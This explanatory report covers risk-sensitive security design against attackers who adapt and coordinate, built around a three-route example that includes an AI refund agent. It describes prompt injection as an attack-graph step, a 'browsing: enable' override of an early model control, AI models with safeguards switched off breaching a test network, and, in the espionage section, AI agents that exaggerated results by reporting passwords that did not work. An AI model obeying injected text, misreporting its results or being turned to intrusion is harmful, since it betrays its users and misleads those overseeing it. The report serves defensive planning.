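# Risk-Sensitive Security Design Against Attackers Who Adapt and Coordinate

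## Fixed defences, adaptive attackers and the example used throughout

Security design means deciding how to protect a system when there isn't enough money, staff or time to protect all of it. A bank or a software firm has many points where someone could break in, and it has to choose which to strengthen and by how much. Most organisations make that choice through risk assessment. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk as typically a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. Risk-sensitive design is a variant in which the designer gives bad outcomes more weight than they would get in an average, usually because one ruinous loss is harder to survive than many small losses with the same total.

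The likelihood of an attack is hard to estimate when the attacker is adaptive. An *adaptive attacker* changes method or target in response to the defence, so the likelihood depends on what the designer is about to build. A town's engineers can estimate floods from old records because floods aren't planned around the town's defences. Burglars, however, study locks and can choose another house or another way in. This report asks how far risk-sensitive design still protects people against such attackers.

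### Two networks

People who work on this subject use "network" to mean two things. One is the set of connected machines under attack, which includes laptops, servers, databases and, increasingly, AI agents (systems in which an AI model takes actions through tools such as e-mail, code or payments). The other is the set of cooperating attackers, who may trade tools, divide up the work and tell each other which defences have weaknesses. A firm can map its machines from its own records, but it has to guess from traces how the attackers are connected. In this report, "network" on its own means the machines, and "group" means the attackers.

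### Routes, attack graphs and expected loss

A *route* is one way of reaching something valuable in a system. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a path from an entry point to a target that never visits the same place twice. If the chance of detection on link e is p(e), and detections on different links are independent, the probability that the attacker gets through unnoticed is the product of (1 − p(e)) over all links in the path. The model excludes loops because an extra link can never lower the chance of getting caught.

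The same multiplication applies to break-ins that need several successes in a row. NIST's *How Secure Is Your Network?* describes a three-step route on which the attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at the first step, 90% at the second and 10% at the third. The attacker completes the whole route about 7% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072). Without the last step the figure would be 72%, so that step provides nearly all the protection on this route.

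An *attack graph* is a map of many such routes, in which each link is a step an attacker can take from one compromised part of the system to the next. According to *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), Phillips and Swiler introduced the formulation, and later researchers wrote programs to generate the graphs automatically. Singhal and Ou's *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (2011) works through a small case with a user's workstation, a file server and a database server behind a firewall. A malicious user at the workstation has three paths to full control of the database server. Two go through the file server and one goes straight to the database server, but all three end by exploiting the same software flaw on the database server. Repairing that flaw would cut off all three paths, while blocking the file server's secure shell (a service used for remote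 log-in) would remove only one. This is why Singhal and Ou warn against judging a network by counting its vulnerabilities.

Attack graphs now extend to AI agents. *ATAG* (2025) adds rules for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. An e-mail containing such text can then be a step in the graph like any other. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes in outside input, runs on a model with a particular known weakness and has no filter that cleans the input. Under another, that agent's weakness can expose the next agent in the chain.

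*Reinforcement* is any added protection that makes a successful attack less likely or less damaging, such as a filter, a repaired flaw or a person who must approve large payments. *Placement* is how the defender divides a limited budget of reinforcement among the routes. A *static defence* is one whose rules and placement stay fixed while attackers observe and probe it. Static defences are easier to run, but attackers can study them for as long as they like.

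*Expected loss* is the average loss, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If an attack on the three-step route above would cost $1 million when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, the expected loss per attempt is $72,000. Singhal and Ou report that commercial attack-graph tools calculate risk this way, by multiplying the chance that a path succeeds by the loss at the end of it. The formula works for a single attempt, but it leaves out how often anyone will try that path, which an adaptive attacker controls.

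### Three things called adaptation

NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for the ways in which adversaries respond to the safeguards they perceive. Three of them matter most here, and writers often lump them together as "adaptation":

- choosing another target, such as a part of the system with weaker protection;
- changing the method while keeping the target;
- waiting for a better moment, perhaps to carry out more surveillance first.

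The NIST guide also lists adding resources to an attack. An attacker may need to do this to adapt in any of the other three ways, so it is not really a separate kind of adaptation.

The three responses affect the defence in different ways. When attackers choose another target, the reinforcement still works, but on a route they no longer use. When they change method, the reinforcement becomes less effective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recalls an early example from language models, in which developers added an instruction such as "browsing: disable" to the text that governs the model, and attackers soon learned to type "browsing: enable". The attackers had the same goal and used the same route, but the defence no longer stopped them. Waiting is harder to detect, because a quiet month after a new control is introduced may mean that the control worked or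 that attackers are still studying it. *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) describes targeted attackers who research the system in advance and wait before acting.

Attackers do not always adapt to a fixed defence, though. Criminologists have studied the same question, which they call displacement, and their results are more encouraging than most security engineers would guess. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. Evaluators looked for displacement 572 times and observed it in 26% of those checks. In 27%, they observed a fall in crime beyond the places or offences the project had targeted. Offenders shifted to another target in 33% of the relevant checks, to another tactic in 22% and to another time in 36%,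 though the last figure is uncertain because it is based on only 31 checks.

The low figures should give a network defender some comfort, but probably not much. The Center explains that most offenders are opportunists who stick to places and techniques they know, while career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to move on. A firm with a customer database has to worry about this second group, and attackers who share what they learn can become familiar with places and techniques that a lone burglar wouldn't know. The Center also concedes that some displaced crime goes undetected. Still, the review gives defenders good reason not to assume that every blocked attack reappears somewhere else.

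### Who moves first

A firm installs its filters, sets its payment limits and trains its staff first, and attackers can then probe these defences before committing to an attack. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, where one side commits first and the other observes the commitment and responds. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) describes one such sequence, in which the defender deploys preventive controls, the attacker observes them and picks an attack, and the defender then recovers if the attack succeeds.

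Lin and colleagues show how much the order of moves matters with a very small example. Two routes lead to two different targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected attack on a route earns the attacker 3 points, and a detected one loses the attacker 1. If the sensor is on the first route, the attacker takes the second. The defender would then want to move the sensor to the second route, but the attacker would respond by switching to the first. Whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them would want to change. If the defender has to pick a route and leave the sensor there in full view, the attacker will use the other route, regardless of where last year's attacks were recorded.

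An adaptive attacker also changes what the defender should aim for. The first part of *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022) treats the flow of contraband along each path into a site as fixed, so the aim is to catch as much as possible. The paper then introduces an adversary who sees the sensors and picks the path with the lowest chance of detection, and the aim becomes raising the detection rate on the weakest path. With the same sensors, a good answer to the first problem can be a poor answer to the second, because it may leave a little-used path with almost no sensors. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) says that a planner who ignores the observer and places assets predictably gives the adversary "a targeting map".

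A real objection to this is that in many cases attackers do little surveillance. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) concedes this, and adds that some defences, such as plainclothes police, are hard to observe even for attackers who try. A defender who plans for a careful observer may therefore be planning for an attacker who never turns up. The usual answer to this objection comes from cryptography and predates computers.

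### Kerckhoffs's rule

In January 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article that set out six requirements for any cipher an army means to use for long. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy must be able to get hold of it without causing trouble. By "secret" he meant the material part of a system, which included its tables, code books and machines, but not the key, which correspondents could change. He required this because many people have to handle code books, and the enemy might capture one in any engagement.

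Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, extends the rule to any security system, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace. He also quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system". Nasr and colleagues apply the assumption to AI by testing defences against attackers who know the design and have plenty of computing power, so that a good result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's lack of knowledge or resources.

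Applied to placement, the rule means that a firm should assume attackers know which routes it has reinforced. Some may not know, but the firm can't check this, and they could find out at any time without warning. The rule still allows secrets that work like keys. For example, Lin and colleagues study a defender who picks at random among several sensor layouts, where the attacker knows the probabilities but not which layout is in use that day. The drawback of the rule is that protecting a route only a well-informed attacker would choose leaves less money for routes that careless attackers use every week.

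### The three-route example

The example used throughout this report is a firm that an attacker could enter by three routes. Route A leads to the customer database. Route B goes through an AI support agent that reads customers' e-mail and issues refunds, so a successful prompt injection could let the attacker steal money directly. Route C leads to the server that builds the firm's software, where an intruder could tamper with the product. Losses are in units of $100,000.

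| Route | Loss from one attack, unprotected | Share of past attacks | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: customer database | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| B: AI support agent | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| C: build server | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| All routes | | 100% | 3.0 |

The expected loss is thus 3.0 units, or $300,000, per attack. Route B accounts for more than half of it, even though an attack on Route A costs twice as much as one on Route B.

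The firm has one unit of reinforcement to divide among the routes. A share x placed on a route prevents the share x of that route's loss. Half a unit on B, for instance, brings the loss from an attack there down from 3 to 1.5, and leaves half a unit for A and C together. Write a, b and c for the three shares, none of them negative, with a + b + c = 1. If attackers go on dividing their attacks as they did in the past, the expected loss per attack is

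0.1 × 6(1 − a) + 0.6 × 3(1 − b) + 0.3 × 2(1 − c).

The percentages in that formula record what attackers did under the old defence, and they may behave differently under the new one. Their *best response*, the attack that gains them most given the defence in place, may be on a route they rarely used before.

The example is much simplified. Its routes are separate, whereas in a real attack graph an intruder on the build server might plant code that reads the customer database, so C would lead to A. Each attack uses one route and causes a known loss. Losses from real refund fraud would range from trivial to enormous, but here the only uncertainty is which route the attacker takes. That uncertainty is still enough to compare expected loss with a measure such as CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction of cases.

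Reinforcement in the example is also unrealistically simple. It works equally well on every route, the last tenth of a unit prevents as much as the first, and it has no side effects. Real protection does have side effects. For example, hardening a machine-learning antivirus system against deception tends to make it worse at spotting new malware, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

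The example includes only one of the three kinds of adaptation, the choice of another target. It does not model time, so attackers cannot wait, and they cannot find a new method that makes the reinforcement on a route worthless. The number of attacks stays the same however strong the defence, which rules out the discouragement that the policing studies often found. The example also assumes that the attacks that cost the firm most gain the attacker most, although a thief might well prefer a quick refund to a database that takes months to sell.

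The most generous assumption is that the firm knows all these figures. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to computer security and found that the standard solutions need complete information, including the adversary's capabilities and preferences, which real defenders seldom have. Even the 10%, 60% and 30% would be doubtful in practice, because a firm can only count the attacks it noticed.

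## Estimate how quickly and cheaply attackers adapt

Last year's attack percentages in the three-route example are a good guide only if attackers keep choosing routes in the same proportions, which depends on how hard it is to switch. If switching is slow and difficult, most attackers will stay put and the defence will work roughly as the firm expected. If switching is easy, the percentages can be wrong within weeks, and even a designer who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may be starting from the wrong probabilities. The firm therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the time and effort switching takes before it tries a more sophisticated method.

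### The switching rule

An attacker switches when the gain from the new route exceeds the cost of finding and learning it. The gain here is the extra gain, meaning what the new route pays minus what the old one still pays. Finding includes scouting and looking for a weakness. Learning includes writing or buying tools and practising with them. The attacker pays these costs once and can then use the route many times, so for an attacker who plans n attacks the condition is

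n × (gain per attack on the new route − gain per attack on the old route) > cost of switching.

Suppose the firm puts half a unit of reinforcement on Route B (the support agent) and half on Route C (the build server). The loss from an attack on B drops from 3 units to 1.5, and on C from 2 to 1, while an attack on Route A (the database) still costs 6. If attackers gain whatever the firm loses, someone used to attacking B could make 4.5 units more by moving to A, and someone used to attacking C could make 5 more. If it costs 6 units ($600,000) to find and learn a way into the database, neither will switch for a single attack. Attacks then stay split across the routes in the same percentages as before, and the expected loss falls from 3.0 to 1.8 units per attack.

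If the switching cost falls tenfold, to 0.6 units, both kinds of attacker gain by moving. Every attack then goes to the database, and the firm loses 6 units per attack, twice the average loss it started with.

Even without the reinforcement, though, the attackers on B would have left at a switching cost of 0.6, because A was already worth 3 units more than B. Yet 60% of attacks went to B when the firm collected its figures, which suggests that the switching cost was higher then or that the attackers didn't know what A was worth. A firm can use its own records in this way to get a rough lower limit for the old switching cost, but not to tell whether the cost has fallen since.

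The number of attacks also matters. An attacker who plans to rob two firms like this one would gain 9 units by leaving the reinforced Route B, so would move even at the old cost of 6.

### The cost of each attempt

Attackers also pay for every attempt, and this determines the lowest chance of success they will accept. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who makes independent attempts on a system. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth G. A rational attacker makes no attempt unless s is greater than 1 − e^(−c/G).

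For the customer database, G is $600,000. If each try costs $60,000, the threshold is 9.5%, so a defence that lets through 5% of tries deters the attacker. If each try costs $6,000, the threshold falls to 1%. The attacker's best plan against the same defence is then to make about 32 tries, which gives an 80% chance of getting in.

The model leaves out a defender who notices the first few failed attempts and responds. This is a big omission, and it suggests that detecting failed attempts becomes more valuable as attempts get cheaper.

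### Attackers who avoid work

The best evidence that attackers are slow to change comes from Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*. They study mass attackers, who go after large numbers of machines with exploits, meaning programs or techniques that take advantage of a particular flaw. A new exploit is expensive to develop and an old one costs very little to keep running, so in their model the attacker puts off the new one as long as

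C / (rN) > δ / (λ + δ) × (θ_new − θ_old).

C is the cost of developing the exploit, N is the number of target machines and r is the revenue from each. The two θ terms are the shares of machines the attacker can break into with and without the new exploit. λ is the rate at which owners repair their machines, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, which measures how much less future money is worth than money now. The attacker compares the cost of the exploit with the extra machines it would let them break into.

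If two flaws are in the same version of the same program, every machine with one flaw has the other. The second exploit therefore opens up no new machines, θ_new − θ_old is zero, and the attacker has no reason to pay for it. The model thus predicts that mass attackers use only one exploit per software version.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on attack records that the security company Symantec had gathered from more than a million machines. They checked whether the later of two attacks on similar systems used the same flaw as the earlier one. The later attack was more likely to reuse the old flaw than to use a new one until about 800 days had passed, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still relied on the same exploit. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), estimated that an exploit lasts two years and found that new ones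 arrived at a pace set by the software's updates, so these attackers do respond to defenders, but slowly.

In the one clear exception to the model's prediction, attackers used two different flaws in version 7 of Internet Explorer. Allodi and colleagues compared the published code for the two exploits and found that one was essentially the other rearranged, with different variable names. The second exploit took almost no extra work, so the attackers used both. This is only one pair of flaws, but it is a real example of what happens when the cost of a new method collapses. Allodi and colleagues note that the all-powerful attacker of traditional security theory, who will use any available flaw, is the special case of their model in which that cost goes to zero.

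Defenders have good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 800-day figure. Symantec's data date from 2013, and the study excludes groups that pick their victims individually. The results for server software were mixed, and the model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines attackers hit. Allodi and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that very few people can write exploits and everyone else has to wait for them. Which explanation is right may not matter much to a defender in 2026, since an AI model that writes exploits would reduce both the cost of exploits and the shortage of people who can write them.

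Most internet users have bad security habits, yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that this is because a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average across everyone it targets. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

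A hypothetical example shows how much this depends on cost. Suppose finding each name costs a dollar, and one account in ten thousand uses the dog's name as its password and holds $2,000. An attacker who looks up a million names spends $1 million to steal $200,000. At ten cents a name, the same attack costs $100,000 and doubles the attacker's money. The users are no longer safe, even though their habits are no worse than before. Florêncio and Herley's argument is sound within its limits, but the protection it describes lasts only while the attacker's work stays expensive.

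### Attacks before the patch

A figure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, seems to contradict the picture of lazy attackers. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The count starts when the software's maker releases a patch (a repair that users can install), usually about when the flaw becomes public. A negative number means that attackers were using the flaw before a patch was available, which makes it a "zero-day" flaw.

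The average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws only after a patch is out. If they exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is −7 days, yet a firm that installs every patch within a week would have been in time for nine of the ten. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the figure to mean that exploitation before a patch is now routine. That may well be true, but a median would be better evidence for it than a mean.

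The choice of cases also lowers the average time to exploit. The average leaves out the many flaws that nobody exploited. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier work in which web attackers used about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. Mandiant's report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, and organisations tend to call in investigators after serious break-ins.

The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 cases were all zero-days. At least two groups used one of them, in Microsoft's SharePoint server software, before the patch, and three more began using it afterwards. If the average counts only the first use of each flaw, as such averages usually do, it leaves out the three later groups, which prompt patching would have stopped. The average may also have been affected by espionage groups, whose share of the groups Mandiant observed doubled between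 2024 and 2025. Changes in the sample could explain some of the fall from 63 days, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

Mandiant's average and the 800 days are compatible because Mandiant measures how early the fastest attackers arrive, while Allodi and colleagues measured how long most attackers keep using the same exploit. A firm can still do well by patching promptly if the fastest attackers aren't interested in it, but otherwise it needs some protection that works before the patch exists, such as keeping the vulnerable server off the internet.

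Attackers in Mandiant's cases also changed methods. E-mail phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords, fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025, while voice phishing, which does the same by phone, rose to 11%. Kutscher attributes the change to better automated e-mail filters. Because these figures are shares of a total, some of the change could come from other kinds of intrusion becoming more or less common. Still, one group in the report calls companies' help desks, pretends to be an employee and asks for a password reset. E-mail filters can't stop these calls, and a caller who has learned the script for one help desk can use it on the next.

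### AI and the cost of switching

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, published three posts in autumn 2026 that bear on switching costs. In September, David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, explained in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) why AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an automated attacker gets a clear signal and can try again. Defensive work often gives no such signal, and defenders have to do it on live systems, where a bad patch can cause as much disruption as an attack. At the time, this was mostly a forecast. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable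 rise in attacks.

By 24 November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software frameworks in which AI agents run the attack. Many of these frameworks were built for testing a client's defences. They search exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run. However, none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

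In terms of the switching rule, finding a route has become much easier. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Ordinary reinforcement still works against attackers who only look for ordinary weaknesses, which is some encouragement for defenders. But the NCSC's phrase "nearly everything it had seen" covers only the attacks that came to its attention. The agency says the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, and warns that future ones may be stealthier. Quieter attackers would be less likely to appear in its cases.

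A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a more worrying result. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. AISI gave the AI models only their objective, which was to take administrative control of the research part of the network.

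*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 completed runs and its GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

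Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions, and several of them made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
- The testers had turned off one of Windows' own security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.
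- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

In other respects, the network may have been harder to attack than a typical company's, because it had no careless employees or forgotten old systems. It was also small and had no cloud services, so it doesn't closely resemble most firms' networks.

The $168 is therefore a poor estimate of what it would cost to break into any particular firm. It leaves out the cost of gaining initial access, avoiding detection by security staff and turning access into money. But the conclusion for the switching rule doesn't depend on a good estimate. If the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be $16,800, or 0.17 units in the three-route example, while an attacker could gain 4.5 units by moving from Route B to Route A. The old percentages would look safe only if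 the firm believed the true cost was more than 2,600 times the measured one.

The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. This is consistent with its November post, which described what attackers had done, whereas the December response concerned what the best models could do with their safeguards off. The practical question is how long attackers will take to gain those capabilities.

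Attackers may not have to wait very long for an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which they could download and run on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long AISI network test cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also an open model. These are prices per test, so a cheaper model that fails more often may not cost less per success. Even so, the spread is about seventyfold, which makes the tenfold fall in the worked example look modest. On AISI's narrower tasks, GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best models from four months earlier, and in another AISI test open models were about seven months behind. If gaps like these persist, attackers could have an open model that matches Astra by about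 the middle of 2027.

Attacks now require less learning too, at least in tests. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, had earlier given people AI assistance with hacking challenges and found no statistically significant benefit. They then gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026, which solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. The agents largely removed the need for a person to understand the attack, which AI assistance had not done.

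Even the cost of inventing new attacks seems to be falling. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in real software, some of it widely used. Successful runs were also substantially cheaper, assuming the same price per unit of text. In an older forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones, which still fits the attacks the agency described in November. It also expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term, which now looks less certain.

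### Sorting the attackers

A firm can't estimate a switching cost for every criminal in the world, but it can sort the attackers it is likely to face into three groups. Reusers keep a method until it stops paying, so last year's percentages are a fair guide to them. Switchers move to another known method or route when it pays better. Inventors create methods that the defence was not built for, so the firm has to plan for some of its reinforcement to fail completely. The sorting can be fairly quick:

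1. Go through the last year or two of incidents, including failed attempts, and group them by attacker as far as the traces allow. Some will be impossible to separate, since one criminal group may break in and pass the access to another within seconds.
2. For each attacker, look at what happened after the firm closed the way in. Someone who tried the same exploit on other machines is a reuser. Someone who telephoned the help desk after the e-mail filter improved is a switcher. Someone who used a flaw before a patch existed is probably an inventor, or a switcher with enough money to buy from one.
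3. Apply the switching rule to each apparent reuser, once with the best guess at the cost and once with a tenth of it. If the answer changes, count that attacker as a switcher.
4. Judge each route by the most adaptable attacker who would profit from it. The customer database is worth 6 units, which would pay for a lot of learning, so the firm should assume switchers there even if its records contain only reusers. For the AI support agent, the best price estimate would come from paying testers to adapt to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did with other AI systems.
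5. Date the result and repeat the exercise every three or four months, which is about how long open models took to catch up on AISI's narrower tasks.

The firm should repeat the estimate sooner if its logs show a shorter gap between the release of a patch and the first attempt to use the flaw. It should also do so if a blocked attacker tries several unrelated weaknesses within the hour, which a person working by hand would rarely do, or if petty fraudsters start using techniques that the firm had previously seen only from specialists. A sudden drop in detected attacks is another reason if the defence hasn't changed, because the attackers may have found tools that are harder to detect.

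Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that a sorting can go out of date quickly. A firm that did the exercise in mid-September could have correctly said that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the new AI capabilities, but nine weeks later the NCSC was reporting such a rise.

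## Find out what attackers share and how they coordinate

Judging attackers one at a time can make a firm feel safer than it is, because a group may switch routes when no member would alone. A thief who would gain 4.5 units by moving from the AI support agent (Route B) to the customer database won't move for a single attack if the switching cost is 6 units. If two such thieves split that cost, each would bear 3 units to gain 4.5, so both would move. Until they moved, the firm's records would show two separate attackers who had only used Route B.

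In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, detected a much more elaborate kind of cooperation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used its AI coding tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers' software split each intrusion into small jobs and gave them to separate AI agents, which worked on several targets in parallel. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The agents kept records good enough for another operator to take over, and the attackers seem to have passed some of their access to other teams.

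Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. The agents often exaggerated, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check the results. Even so, Anthropic needed ten days to map the whole operation, and banned accounts as it identified them.

The campaign combined four forms of coordination, but many groups use only one or two. Each form weakens a fixed defence differently.

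| Form of coordination | Effect on a fixed defence | Possible trace in a firm's records |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | A minor break-in turns serious before staff respond | Two unrelated sets of tools on one machine within minutes |
| Shared knowledge | A weakness that one attacker finds is soon open to all | Apparent strangers trying the same unusual trick in the same week |
| Many accounts | Limits on each account no longer limit the total | New accounts that send refunds to the same place |
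| Simultaneous attack | Staff run out, and nobody has time to learn from the first attack | Alerts on unrelated routes in the same hour |

### Division of labour

Criminals who break into a company's network often hand their access to a second group to carry out the final attack, such as installing ransomware that locks the victim's files until the victim pays. Kutscher reports that the median time between the first break-in and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

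Twenty-two seconds is too short for one criminal group to negotiate the sale of access to another. Kovacs (2026) reports in SecurityWeek's *Initial Access Handoff Shrinks From Hours to 22 Seconds* that, according to Mandiant's researchers, the first intruder may in many cases install the second group's software automatically instead of advertising the access on a criminal forum. If so, handoffs are shorter partly because the second group has in effect ordered the access in advance, and not only because attackers work faster. The figure measures the handoff, not how quickly victims lose their files. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days.

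The change matters most to security teams that leave minor alerts for later in the day. In 2022, a team that cleaned up every infected laptop within eight hours would have finished before the second group got in in more than half of these cases. By 2025, the same team would have been too late in at least half, and probably in nearly all. The share of ransomware cases that began with an earlier intruder's access also rose from 15% to 30% in a year.

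Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent. This is sensible but would waste a lot of effort, because most routine alerts are minor. A firm could have its systems disconnect a suspicious laptop automatically and accept that some employees will lose an hour's work unnecessarily.

### Shared knowledge

Attackers can share methods even if they never meet. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a method Anthropic had documented in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download public software that reproduces much of the method. The cases show that it spread from a well-funded group to individuals in less than a year. Because they were the most notable cases among people misusing Claude, they don't show how common the method is among attackers in general.

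The same report describes several criminal groups that Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The groups had their own tools but followed the same sequence, from collecting stolen passwords to extortion. A filter that recognises one group's tools would miss the others, while a control on a step they all need, such as bulk export of customer records, might stop several.

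Sharing also changes how losses are spread across years, even when the average stays the same. Suppose a firm faces 50 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success. If the attackers work separately and their chances are independent, the firm can expect about one success a year and will almost never have more than five. If they all use the same method, which has a 2% chance of working against this firm, then in most years no attempt succeeds, but there is a 2% chance that all 50 do. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so a designer who looks only at expected loss would treat them alike. A risk-sensitive designer would distinguish between them, which is one of the better arguments for risk-sensitive design.

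### Many accounts

Limits on failed attempts are among the oldest defences in computing. They work by counting, so they depend on what the firm counts. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the firm bans an account after 5 failures, that chance falls to 4.9% per account. But an attacker with 100 accounts can make 500 tries, which gives a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

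Independence here means that a failure gives no information about the next try. This is rarely quite true, and assuming it can lead to errors in either direction. If an attacker sends the same text 500 times to a filter that always gives the same answer, and the first try fails, the rest will too. In a less extreme case, suppose there is a 50% chance that the system is immune to the attacker's method and a 50% chance that each try succeeds 2% of the time. The average chance per try is still 1%, but the results are very different from those of independent tries.

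| Tries | Independent, 1% each | Half the time immune, otherwise 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (one account) | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 (100 accounts) | 99.3% | 50% |

A firm that tested its defence with one account at a time could hardly tell the two cases apart, because 4.9% and 4.8% are almost the same. It would need hundreds of tries to learn whether its real risk was 50% or close to 100%.

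Learning, by contrast, raises the chance that at least one try succeeds. If the first try had a 1% chance and each failure raised the next try's chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be 99.8%, rather than 63% without learning. Attackers who share their failures can learn like this across accounts, so banning an account doesn't remove what the group learned from it.

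Bans are better understood as adding to an attacker's costs than as limiting the number of attempts. If tries are independent, the attacker uses up about 20 accounts on average before succeeding. At $50 per usable account, bans add roughly $1,000 to the cost of each success, which won't deter an attack on the support agent worth $300,000. If the firm allowed refunds only on accounts with a year of purchases, an account might cost far more than $50, and the same ban would be a much stronger deterrent.

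Attackers can get access to large numbers of accounts through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes rivals who use resellers to collect an AI model's answers in bulk and copy the model. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts in a single network and replaced those that Anthropic banned. People seeking fraudulent refunds could use the same kind of supplier.

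### Simultaneous attack

In October 2026, attackers used an open-source tool called CyberStrikeAI to divide their work among 44 AI agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises an analysis by TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, whose researchers found the attackers' server exposed on the internet. In a short period, the agents probed at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. The count covers every organisation known to have been probed, whether or not anything was stolen. TrendAI says the agents looked for familiar weaknesses, but in many more places at once.

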